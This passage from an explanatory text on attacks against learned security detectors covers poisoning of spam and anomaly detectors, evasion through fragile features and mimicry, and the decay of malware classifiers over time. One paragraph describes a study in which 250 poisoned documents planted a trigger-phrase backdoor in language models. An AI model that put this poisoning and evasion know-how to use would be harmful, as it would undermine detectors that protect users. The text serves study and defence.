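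The attack was more effective when the attacker added chaff gradually. In this *boiling frog* version, the attacker increased the chaff by about 5% a week over three weeks, and the chance of evading detection reached 50%. A detector that retrains each week accepts a little more chaff as normal each time. Using more than four patterns didn't solve the problem.

### How far a centre can move

These experiments show that particular attacks work, but a defender also wants to know the most that any attack could achieve. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) answers this question for a very simple detector. The detector computes the average, or centre, of n training points and flags any input further than a distance r from that centre. After each accepted input, it updates the average.

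The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious input that lies outside the sphere of radius r. The best strategy is to repeatedly send points just inside the sphere, in the direction of the malicious input. Each point moves the centre slightly closer to that input. How many points this takes depends on whether the detector keeps all its training points or discards an old one for every new one.

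| Training data | Furthest movement after i attack points, in radii | Points to move 0.18 radii, n = 1,000 | Points to move 3 radii, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All points ever accepted | ln(1 + i/n) | 198 | 19,086 |
| A fixed number n | i/n | 180 | 3,000 |

In the first row, each new point counts for less than the one before it, so the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance. But a detector that never discards old points also adapts more and more slowly to real changes in traffic. Limiting the detector to a fixed number of points keeps it adaptable, but the attacker's effort then grows only in proportion to the distance.

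The difference between the two rows may hardly matter for real attacks. Kloft and Laskov compared 20 kinds of attack on web servers with 1,000 legitimate requests, and all the attacks lay within 0.18 radii of the sphere. At that distance, unlimited memory forces the attacker in the example to add only 18 more points.

A limit on the attacker's share of the traffic gives much better protection. Let that share be ν, and let D be the distance in radii that the centre has moved from its original position. The attacker's points pull it outwards with a strength of ν, while legitimate points pull it back with a strength of (1 − ν)·D. The two balance when

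D = ν / (1 − ν).

On average, the centre cannot move beyond this point, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can move it by up to 0.053 radii. To move it 0.18 radii, the attacker needs 0.18 / 1.18, or about 15%, of the traffic. Across the 20 kinds of attack, the required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. In a simulation of the attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

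The balance depends on legitimate requests continuing to enter the training data. If the sphere moves far enough to exclude some of these requests, they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose to stop learning and restore a safe version whenever the false positive rate exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.5%, an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.058 radii instead of 0.053.

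The analysis also assumes that the average of legitimate traffic stays constant, so it leaves out the natural drift that was the reason for updating the detector. Supplying 5% of the traffic may be impractical for an attacker on a popular website but easy on a quiet one.

### A limit for every learner

Kearns and Li proved a more general result in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). If at least ε / (1 + ε) of the training examples are malicious, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε. For ε = 5%, the threshold is about 4.8%.

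To see why, suppose there are 10,000 honest messages, of which 500 contain "voucher" and are otherwise alike. Either all voucher messages are spam or all are legitimate, and the learner must infer which from the labels. The attacker adds 500 more voucher messages with the wrong label, 4.8% of the resulting 10,500. In both cases the training data now contain 500 voucher messages labelled as spam and 500 labelled as legitimate, so the learner can't tell the cases apart. Whichever label it assigns is wrong in one of them, and there it misclassifies all the voucher messages, 5% of honest mail. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same.

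The result applies to worst-case guarantees, so a detector with 5% malicious training data may still do well in practice. It also assumes that the attacker can attach either label, whereas the spammer who attacks SpamBayes can add only messages labelled as spam. A learner designed for this restriction could treat the 500 legitimate labels as correct and would correctly classify voucher messages as legitimate. Controlling who may supply labels can therefore help more than improving the algorithm.

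### Removing suspicious examples

*Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* distinguishes two ways to defend a learner. One is *data sanitisation*, which removes suspicious examples before training. The other is to train with an algorithm that tolerates some bad examples.

Nelson and colleagues proposed a sanitisation method called Reject On Negative Impact. They trained SpamBayes on 20 messages, with and without the suspect message, and compared the errors on 50 others. They repeated this five times with different samples. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all the dictionary messages and rejected no ordinary spam.

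The same method could not detect focused attacks. A message designed to block next month's bid barely worsens how the filter classifies mail already in the training data, so testing on that mail reveals nothing unusual. The "quillon" messages would go undetected for the same reason.

Sanitisation often means discarding *outliers*, points that lie far from the rest of their class. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates approximate upper limits on the damage an attacker can do to a learner protected this way. Two image datasets were hard to poison even with a simple defence, but 3% poisoned data raised the error on a dataset of film reviews from 12% to 23%. An attacker who knows the outlier test can choose points that just pass it, or place poisoned points close together so that none of them looks isolated. In the voucher example there are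 no outliers to find, since the attacker's messages differ from honest ones only in their labels.

Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the poisoned messages in and adjusting the cut-offs to the new scores. The filter then no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam, but with 1% attack messages it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", leaving the user to sort it.

### Robust statistics

Robust statistics studies estimates that a minority of bad data cannot move very far. The median is robust, unlike the average, which a single enormous value can shift by any amount. An attacker who controls less than half the values can't push the median outside the range of the others. An estimate's *breakdown point* is the share of the data an attacker must control to move it arbitrarily far, and the median's is one half.

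The attacker still has some influence below the breakdown point. If an attacker supplies 10% of the values and makes them all very large, the median of the combined data lies at the 56th percentile of the honest values instead of the 50th. This small shift may be enough for the attacker. Barreno also expects a robust algorithm to do somewhat worse when there is no attack, because it gives less weight to unusual but genuine data.

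For network traffic, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) replaced ordinary PCA with a robust version that is less sensitive to bursts. Poisoning distorted the original model considerably but had little effect on the robust one. This kind of robustness works against attacks that have to shift the whole model. It offers much less protection against a backdoor, which can leave the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs unchanged.

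### Newer measurements

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares how false labels and backdoors affect three common kinds of classifier. Each classifier was trained on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and tested on 2,000 others. One attack gave random false labels to a randomly chosen share of the training images. The other put a small white square in the corner of some images and labelled them all as the digit 0. The results below are for training sets with a fifth of the images poisoned.

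| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with false labels | Accuracy with backdoor | Images with the square classified as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Linear SVM | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

False labels hardly affected the random forest, but it learned the backdoor perfectly, so a model that resists one kind of poisoning may not resist another. The backdoor had very little effect on ordinary accuracy. Results on pictures of clothing were similar, and in every test the backdoor worked on at least 96.7% of the images with the square.

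These conditions were easy for the attacker, because even the lowest poisoning rate in the study, 5%, meant 400 altered images, and nobody removed suspicious images. But the false labels were random, so an attacker who chose them carefully might do more harm to the random forest than the table shows.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how few poisoned examples are enough to create a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random text, so that the models would produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked for every size of model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of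 its training text.

This seems to conflict with the results of Kloft and Laskov, in which the attacker's share of the data determines the outcome. The toy filter suggests how both can be true. Suppose its maker had a million messages of each kind instead of a thousand. The shopkeeper's 400 messages would leave the weight of "meeting" at −1.2, because 90,000 other spam messages and 300,000 legitimate ones contain the word. The 20 "quillon" messages would still produce a weight of −3.0, because none of the clean messages contain the word. A large amount of clean data can therefore protect a detector from a general loss of accuracy and still leave it open to a backdoor.

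Language models do not learn by counting words in this way, so the explanation may not apply to them. The study also tested a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and it leaves open whether a similar number of documents would be enough for more complicated behaviour or much larger models.

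## Why detectors trained on past data fail against an attacker

Researchers often attribute the weakness of learned detectors to the original design of machine-learning methods. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues write that machine-learning techniques "were not originally designed to withstand manipulations" by intelligent adversaries. Kloft and Laskov make the same point about learning methods but qualify it with "usually". Neither statement explains how a detector that does well on past data can fail completely under attack. The full argument for how this can happen has five premises.

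1. Training favours features that separated malicious from legitimate inputs in the past, whatever it would cost an attacker to change them.
2. Attackers can change some of these features while the attack keeps working.
3. A detector can give any label to inputs unlike its training data without making more training errors.
4. Attackers can find inputs that exploit these weaknesses.
5. Accuracy on held-out data reveals none of this.

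### Training takes no account of what a feature costs to change

The toy filter gives "meeting" a weight of −1.2 because the word occurs in 9% of spam and 30% of legitimate mail. Suppose another feature, whether the recipient has ever written to the sender, has the same two frequencies. It gets the same weight, although any spammer can type "meeting" and few can get strangers to write to them first.

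Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this idea a precise form. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and scale each feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some positive ρ, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

It is *γ-robustly useful* if it still predicts the label after the attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with the minimum over all permitted δ.

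A fragile feature (Ilyas and colleagues call it "non-robust") meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. For example, the absence of "meeting" has a usefulness of 0.27 as a sign of spam on the toy filter's training data. If spammers can add the word to all their messages, the figure falls to −0.88, and its absence then indicates a legitimate message. Standard training depends only on usefulness before any manipulation.

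To find out how much fragile features contribute, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs almost imperceptibly so that a standard neural network assigned each one to a wrong class. They then labelled each photograph with that wrong class and trained a new network on them. To a person, every label in this training set looks wrong, yet the new network classified unaltered test photographs fairly well.

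| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class determined by the true one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the last row, the visible content of the images consistently points to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on it would do worse than guessing. The network must have learned from the tiny alterations, which therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs.

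A companion experiment is less convincing. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set restricted to the features that an attack-resistant network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly resistant network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), and their network was only 2.0% accurate under one attack, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on manipulated images. They conclude that the restricted set still contained fragile features.

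*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that fragile features are not as useful as natural ones, because if they were, they should be enough on their own for learning good representations of images. This objection matters less for a detector, which can rely on any feature that helps with its one task. A more relevant objection is that past data include past manipulation, so retraining corrects the weight of a word that spammers have been adding. But this happens only after the attack, and only for features that attackers have already used.

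### Changing features without breaking the attack

Attackers have to keep their malware working, which limits how they can change it. In *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017) tested whether this leaves attackers too few options to evade detection in Flash, a format for animations and games on web pages. They collected 6,635 files, a third of them malicious, and built a detector that counts a file's parts, such as frames and sounds, and its references to system functions. The detector uses the 50 features whose frequencies differed most between malicious and benign files, and caps each count at 10.

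As in the PDF experiments, the simulated attacker could add content but not remove any. At a false positive rate of 5%, all the SVMs missed every malicious file after 100 additions. A random forest still detected 40% of them, but the attack had been designed against an SVM, and Maiorca and colleagues say that a stronger attack might succeed more often.

An attacker who can only add content can copy the feature values of any legitimate file whose values are all at least as high as the malware's. For example, malware with two scripts and one frame can imitate a game with five scripts and eight frames, but not an animation without scripts. This restriction would protect the detector if malware needed something that legitimate files rarely contain, but Maiorca and colleagues found no such feature among those they used. They simulated the attack by changing feature values and built only a few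 working files by hand, so some of the simulated changes might be harder to make in real files than the results suggest.

The objection therefore holds for some features but not others. A rule about what malware must contain is useful if legitimate files lack that content. If the rule only prevents an attacker from deleting features, the attacker may still have thousands of legitimate files to imitate.

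### Blind spots

Fifty yes-or-no features have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations. A million training files cover fewer than one in a billion of these, but the detector still assigns a label to all the rest.

A detector's error rate is a sum over inputs,

error = Σ P(x) · P(label assigned to x is wrong).

Where P(x) = 0, the label doesn't affect the sum. Biggio and Roli describe the resulting *blind spots* as a simple consequence of the stationarity assumption. Under that assumption, inputs never come from these empty regions, but an attacker can create inputs that do.

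The toy filter passes a message containing all five of its words. If no training message contains all five, we could add an exception that flags such messages without changing the training error, so the training data don't determine which label is correct.

The label is not always arbitrary, since the algorithm extrapolates from familiar inputs, often sensibly. The toy filter does this by adding up weights learned from ordinary mail. But extrapolation works only when the assumption behind it holds, which here is that three harmless words make up for two suspicious ones in any message. A spammer who can predict how a filter extrapolates can also exploit it.

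Crawford and colleagues investigated how often attacks on image classifiers exploit fragile features rather than a weakness peculiar to one trained network. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output before and after each attack. If the copies also changed their answer, the attack had probably altered a predictive feature that all the networks use. If they didn't, the attack had exploited a quirk of one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an *adversarial bug*.

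Weak attacks found many bugs specific to one network, while stronger attacks mostly altered features that networks share. Small image changes usually undid the attacks that relied on bugs. After the small random rotations, crops and colour changes used in training were applied, ordinary attack images kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images designed to fool only one network kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

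These results support both explanations, though Crawford and colleagues expect most attacks to fall between the two. An adversarial bug is also not quite the same as a blind spot. Any filter that adds up word weights may let the five-word message through, even if no such message appears in anyone's training data. Several models can share a blind spot because they extrapolate in the same way.

### Mimicry

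In *mimicry*, the attacker gives a malicious input the same feature values as legitimate inputs. The malicious input then lies where training data are plentiful, and no learner can separate it from them without more information.

Suppose a detector's only feature is the number of frames in a file. It was trained on 1,000 malicious files, of which 960 have few frames and 40 have many, and 1,000 legitimate files, all with many frames. None of these files has thousands of frames. The detector flags files with few frames and passes the rest, including any with thousands. An attacker can evade it by adding enough frames to the 960 files it would catch.

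| Attack | Error before | Error under attack | Lowest possible error after retraining on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of frames (blind spot) | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Many frames (mimicry) | 2% | 50% | 50% |

The detector misses all the malicious files in both cases. Retraining fixes the first failure, as long as the attacker doesn't change the files again, because the detector can learn to flag files with thousands of frames without flagging legitimate ones. Retraining can't fix the second, because 1,000 malicious and 1,000 legitimate files now have the same feature value, so either label is wrong for half of them.

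Maiorca and colleagues express the distinction as a sum. Let E be the detector's error before the attack, Eₐ its error under attack, and E* the lowest error any detector using the same features could achieve under attack. Then

Eₐ − E = (E* − E) + (Eₐ − E*).

They call the first term the vulnerability of the features and the second the vulnerability of the learning algorithm. (Strictly, their E is also the lowest achievable error, as it is in the example.) The 48-point increase comes entirely from the algorithm in the first row of the table and entirely from the features in the second.

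For the Flash detector, they estimated the first term from the overlap between malicious and legitimate files. When both classes are equally common, the unavoidable error is at most half this overlap. This limit rose by 0.076 after 100 additions, and by 0.131 when the attacker targeted an SVM retrained on earlier attacks. Retraining therefore led the attacker to produce files more like legitimate ones, and made the detector only slightly more robust.

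Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the features themselves are weak, but their evidence only partly supports this. Their estimate assumes that both classes follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width, and an upper limit on the error can rise without the error rising equally. Retraining on 3,000 attack examples also barely affected ordinary performance, which they attribute to the attacks still being considerably different from legitimate files. If so, the attacks did not yet mimic them perfectly, and the detector probably failed because of both weak features and blind spots.

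### Finding the inputs

Attacks developed on a surrogate model can also fool the target detector because, according to Šrndić and Laskov, different models rely on many of the same patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea for fragile features by training five network designs on images altered to fool one particular network. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by attacks on that network. The result fits the explanation, though five designs are a small sample.

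An adversarial bug is specific to one trained model, so an attacker who works only with a surrogate will probably miss it. Keeping a detector secret and limiting queries should therefore help more against bugs than against attacks on features that different models share. Neither measure helps much against mimicry, because the attacker may need only some legitimate files and a rough idea of the detector's features.

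### What held-out data cannot show

Held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data, so fragile features predict their labels well and no test inputs fall in the detector's blind spots. The better a fragile feature separates the classes, the more it raises the test score.

In the ordinary test of the Flash detector, the random forest detected more than 98% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 2%, and the SVM with an RBF kernel did about as well. No one could predict from these figures that 100 additions would defeat the SVM completely.

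Testing on later data is more demanding, but it doesn't measure how well detectors cope with files designed to evade them. Maiorca and colleagues also trained their detectors on malware seen before 2016 and tested them on 787 malicious files from 2016. The detectors ranked in the reverse of their order in the ordinary test. The linear SVM, which had done poorly in that test at low false positive rates, detected 77.9% of the files. The RBF SVM detected 69.5%, and the random forest, previously the best, detected only 65.7%.

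Test data do contain some manipulation, because old malware was written to evade older detectors, but that manipulation wasn't aimed at the detector being tested. Kloft and Laskov go further and argue that experiments can't establish security at all, because security concerns what could happen, not what happens on average. Their argument applies mainly to favourable results, since a successful attack does prove that the detector is vulnerable.

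### Faults of the algorithm and faults of the features

Blind spots are a fault of the learning algorithm, since a different algorithm could use the same features to enclose the legitimate data more tightly and flag the empty regions. To stop successful mimicry, the detector has to measure different features, because the existing ones don't distinguish the attack from legitimate data.

A detector may rely on fragile features because of its training algorithm or because the data contain no better ones. If the data also contain features that are hard to change, an algorithm that accounts for this difficulty can give them more weight. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate, fragile one because of how the algorithm works. If every useful feature is easy to change, as Maiorca and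 colleagues believe of their Flash features, even a better algorithm can only choose among fragile features.

The division is less clear for deep neural networks, which compute their own features from raw data. Biggio and Roli describe a defence for a robot's vision system that rejected images whose features were far from those of any training example. It worked only against small changes to an image. Larger changes made the features indistinguishable from those of another object, although the image still looked like the original to a person. The last stage faced mimicry, but the fault was in how the earlier stages had learned to compute features. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend retraining or redesigning those stages.

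### Would more data or larger models help?

More data of the same kind would not cover the inputs where P(x) = 0. It would let the detector estimate the usefulness of fragile features more precisely, but it would not make those features less fragile. More data can help a learner that is trained to be robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that such a learner may need far more examples than ordinary accuracy requires.

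A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each averaging +1 for malicious inputs and −1 for legitimate ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner uses the feature values of one malicious example as its weights. The score of a new malicious input is then about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so fewer than one in 1,000 falls below the cut-off at zero.

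Suppose the attacker shifts every feature by 0.5. The weights learned from one example are mostly noise and have an average size of 4.1, so the attack lowers the score by about 20,000 and almost always succeeds. If the learner averages 25 examples, much of the noise cancels out and the average size falls to about 1.2. The same attack lowers the score by only about 5,800 and almost always fails. The learner needed only one example to be accurate but many more to be robust. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples any learner needs for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

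Later work found easier ways to meet this need. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that unlabelled examples can close the gap in the same model. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images also raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by more than five percentage points over earlier methods. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy under attack with their best network. They predicted that further scaling of model size and data would slowly raise accuracy to a ceiling of about 90%. Human accuracy seemed to have a similar ceiling, because some of the altered images no longer showed the original object.

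More data and larger models therefore help, at considerable expense, when the classes remain distinguishable after the attack, but they don't help against mimicry. In the 10,000-feature example, an attacker who can shift every feature by 2 gives malicious inputs exactly the same distribution as legitimate ones, so a detector couldn't separate them even with unlimited data. The image experiments also limit attackers to tiny changes in each pixel, a limit that malware authors don't face.

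### Does anomaly detection avoid the problem?

An anomaly detector learns only what normal inputs look like and treats unfamiliar inputs as suspicious by default. It therefore seems well protected against blind spots, and it doesn't need examples of future attacks.

The drawback is that harmless but unusual traffic causes many false alarms. If a network carries ten million connections a day, 100 of them malicious, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. Even if it catches every attack, only about 1% of its alarms are real.

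Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked in *Outside the Closed World* why network operators rarely used learned anomaly detectors despite extensive research. They argued that learning algorithms are better at recognising things similar to what they have seen than at finding something new. Network traffic also varies enormously, mistakes can have serious consequences, and an alarm that only flags traffic as unusual leaves the operator to work out what happened. Operators who loosen the detector to reduce false alarms make it easier for attackers to evade it.

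Anomaly detection doesn't prevent mimicry either, since an attack that looks normal raises no alarm. If the detector keeps updating its model of normal traffic, an attacker may be able to shift that model by poisoning the training data. Sommer and Paxson thought that sophisticated evasion was a small risk in many environments, because most attackers look for easy victims and would not spend the necessary time and skill. Their view gives reason to doubt how often the five-premise argument matters in practice, but it doesn't make anomaly detectors secure against an attacker who makes the effort.

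### Were detectors "not designed" for manipulated inputs?

Theories of learning and decision-making under worst-case conditions are older than the research on spam filters that began in 2004. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, trace the idea to Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory of the 1940s. Wald studied *minimax* rules, which minimize the worst possible expected loss. In robust statistics, Peter Huber's 1964 model allowed a fixed share of the data to come from any distribution. Kloft and Laskov cite several results from 1988 onwards on learning from corrupted examples, including one by Kearns and Li.

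Huber's model and the work of Kearns and Li limit the harm from poisoned training examples, but they assume that nobody manipulates the inputs the finished detector has to label. They don't cover a spammer who leaves the training data alone and adds the word "meeting" to tomorrow's mail.

Minimax classifiers came closer to withstanding an attacker. According to Li and colleagues, Lanckriet's group looked for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error when only the mean and covariance of each class are known. For instance, if the average spam score is three standard deviations above the cut-off, at most 1 / (1 + 3²) = 10% of spam can score below it, whatever the shape of the distribution. But this guarantee depends on the mean staying the same. When spammers add "meeting", "agenda" and "regards" to messages that lack them, every score falls by 2.8, which lowers the mean, and the 10% limit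 no longer applies.

Deployed detectors did not use these methods. Kloft and Laskov say that the results on corrupted data were not connected to the algorithms in modern use. Another likely reason is that none of these theories modelled a sender who rewrites a message to suit the filter. Robust methods also tend to lose some accuracy on clean data, and a naive Bayes filter needs only counts. These last two reasons are inferred from how the methods work, not from statements by the filters' makers.

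Learned detectors became popular partly because attackers kept altering their inputs to avoid signatures, and the detectors were promoted as tolerant of such changes. Their designers therefore knew about manipulation, but they usually did not account for an attacker who studies the learned rule itself.

It is fair to say that detectors were "usually not designed for manipulated inputs" if this refers to manipulation aimed at the learned rule. This explains failures caused by blind spots and careless use of fragile features, which a different algorithm might have avoided. It doesn't explain failures caused by mimicry, because even a detector designed with an attacker in mind will fail if its features let malicious inputs look exactly like legitimate ones.

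## Retraining as attacks and data change

Retraining can repair many of a detector's failures once the defender has examples of the attack. *Reactive security* relies on a cycle of such repairs.

1. An attacker finds an input that the detector misses and uses it.
2. Someone discovers the misses, for instance because users report them.
3. Experts label examples of the new attack.
4. The defender retrains the detector on old and new examples and puts it into service.
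5. The attacker looks for an input that the new version misses.

Sethi and colleagues contrast this with *proactive* security, which is meant to make attacks harder before they happen. Proactive measures make a detector take longer to break, and reactive ones make it faster to repair. If breaking takes *a* days and repairing takes *r* days in every round, attacks get through for a share *r* / (*a* + *r*) of the time. If a spammer finds a new disguise in one day and the provider needs seven days to retrain, the spam gets through on seven days out of eight. Cutting the repair to one day reduces this to half the time.

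Even fast retraining repairs a detector only after an attack has first been used. That may be tolerable for spam, but a single missed malicious program can encrypt a company's files.

Labelling accounts for part of the delay. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of how researchers test malware detectors, cites earlier findings that antivirus verdicts on a file settle after about a year and that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malicious files a day in 2025, according to *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026). Defenders must choose between training on old attacks with reliable labels and training on newer ones with some wrong labels. They also have to notice that something has changed, which is difficult because missed malware raises no alarm.

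### How fast detectors decay

Cross-validation hides decay because it mixes files of all dates. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split usually puts files from the same families in both the training and test data.

Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of them malicious. They tested two published detectors: DREBIN, a linear SVM that uses properties such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid, a random forest that uses patterns of calls between functions. Their measure was the *F1 score*,

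F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged apps that are malicious and R is the detection rate. In ten-fold cross-validation, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. Trained on 2014 and tested on the following two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

The share of malware in the test data can also hide decay. With 90% malware in both training and test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even in the time-ordered test, only slightly above the 0.95 that a detector would score by flagging every app.

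Pendlebury and colleagues require that all training files predate all test files, that malicious and legitimate test files come from the same period, and that the share of malware be realistic. The second condition stops a detector from telling malicious from legitimate files by their age, for example because only the legitimate files use a system function introduced after the malware was written.

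Later studies cover longer periods. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on the first two years. The results below are for gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Test data | F1 | Malware missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
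| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Results varied greatly from year to year. Malware was scarce in some later years, which lowers F1 but doesn't explain why the detector missed a larger share of it. The false positive rate fell, which would have reassured anyone who judged the detector by users' complaints about blocked apps.

Tests on Windows malware show a smaller decline over shorter periods. Saul and colleagues trained boosted trees on files from September 2019 and earlier, and F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year. In the first month, the model missed 3.6% of malware from families in its training data. By the twelfth month it missed 15.3%, so new families were not the only cause of the decline. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of a similar detector fell from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. *EXE-Bench* (2026)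 uses data collected five years after the training data and criticises earlier temporal analysis for ignoring how many files each period contains. An average of monthly scores can give a month with a handful of files as much weight as a month with thousands.

Attackers may not be the only cause of this decay. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found that the features of legitimate Android apps moved further from their 2013 values than those of malware did, probably because the system and developers' habits changed. None of the malware was aimed at the models tested, so these studies don't show how attackers adapt to a detector. They also exclude apps that only one to three antivirus scanners flagged, which may be among the hardest to classify, so their figures could be optimistic.

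### Choosing what to label

In *active learning*, the defender selects the examples that experts label. The usual method is *uncertainty sampling*, in which the detector scores the new files each month and experts label the ones with scores closest to the cut-off. The defender then adds these to the training data and retrains. With the toy filter's cut-off of 1.0, "Are you free for a meeting?", which scores 0.8, would go to an expert, but Anna's agenda, at −2.8, would not.

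Pendlebury and colleagues tested this over 24 months. The figures are averages of the monthly F1 scores.

| Apps labelled in two years | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The 709 labels amount to about 30 a month, less than half a day's work at 80 a day. Labelling everything would take more than 37 days of work each month and gain almost nothing over labelling a quarter of the data. Even with every label, MaMaDroid performed well below DREBIN, so fresh data did not make up for its weaker features.

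The defender can instead quarantine uncertain files until someone inspects them. This raised DREBIN's average to 0.72 but required quarantining 10,283 apps. It lowered MaMaDroid's average to 0.28.

Over longer periods, active learning slows the decline but does not stop it. Kamol and colleagues gave one such method 400 labels a month, and its F1 fell from 0.96 in 2014 to 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 in 2018–2025. Without updates, the best detector they tested on the same features scored 0.36 in the last period. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, also concludes that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

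Better features can replace some of the labelling. On Windows files, Saul and colleagues found that adding labels for a random 1% of each month's files raised the average detection rate from 93.6% to 95.8%. Their system, Trident, reached 96.4% without retraining. It combines boosted trees, a language model, and rules that the language model writes about how a program behaves in a *sandbox*, an isolated test environment. These rules can still apply to new malware, which often behaves like old malware even when the file looks different. But some malware recognises a sandbox and behaves harmlessly there, which leaves little malicious behaviour for the rules to detect.

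An attacker can get past uncertainty sampling by changing a malicious file until its score is clearly benign. In the toy filter, the prize message scores −2.8 after the spammer's best five changes, as low as Anna's message, so uncertainty sampling would never select it for an expert to label. Labelling some files at random guards against this, because random selection doesn't depend on the score.

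### Detecting a change in the data

A *drift detector* checks the inputs for changes, so it can work without labels. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around most of a set of examples.

1. Sort the files by date and divide them into batches of 50.
2. Fit the boundary to the first batch and divide the number of files outside it by the number inside.
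3. Compute the same ratio for the next batch, using the same boundary.
4. If the ratio has changed by more than a set threshold, retrain the classifier and fit a new boundary. Otherwise keep both.

Suppose 5 of the first 50 files lie outside the boundary and 15 of the next 50 lie outside it. The ratio of files outside to files inside rises from 5/45 ≈ 0.11 to 15/35 ≈ 0.43, and a threshold of 0.2 would trigger retraining.

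Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared this method with two others, one based on how neatly the files cluster and the other on a statistical test for whether two distributions differ. All three achieved accuracy comparable to retraining on every batch, with far fewer retrainings. However, retraining still needed labels, and the classifiers only had to tell malware families apart. The researchers also tuned the classifiers on the test data, which they acknowledge gives an upper bound on performance.

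Data can change without making a detector less accurate. If a shop redesigns its newsletter, an alarm that monitors the data for changes may go off even though the spam filter still works well. Conversely, spam that mimics legitimate mail may get past the filter without setting off the alarm.

### Attacks that must also avoid the drift detector

Some drift detectors score individual files so that analysts can inspect the most unusual ones. Malware then has to evade the classifier without looking unusual to the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on two such systems, CADE and Transcendent.

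CADE uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each file to a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. Training also pulls files of the same class together and pushes the classes apart. For each class, CADE compares a file's distance d from the class's centre with the median distance m of the training files:

score = |d − m| / (b·m),

where b is a constant. It keeps the lowest score over all classes, so a file counts as unusual only if it fits no class.

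Transcendent measures how far a file is from the boundary between the classes. The file's *credibility* is the share of training files in its predicted class that are no further from the boundary than it is. Transcendent multiplies credibility by one minus the corresponding share for the other class, and marks the file as unusual if the product is low.

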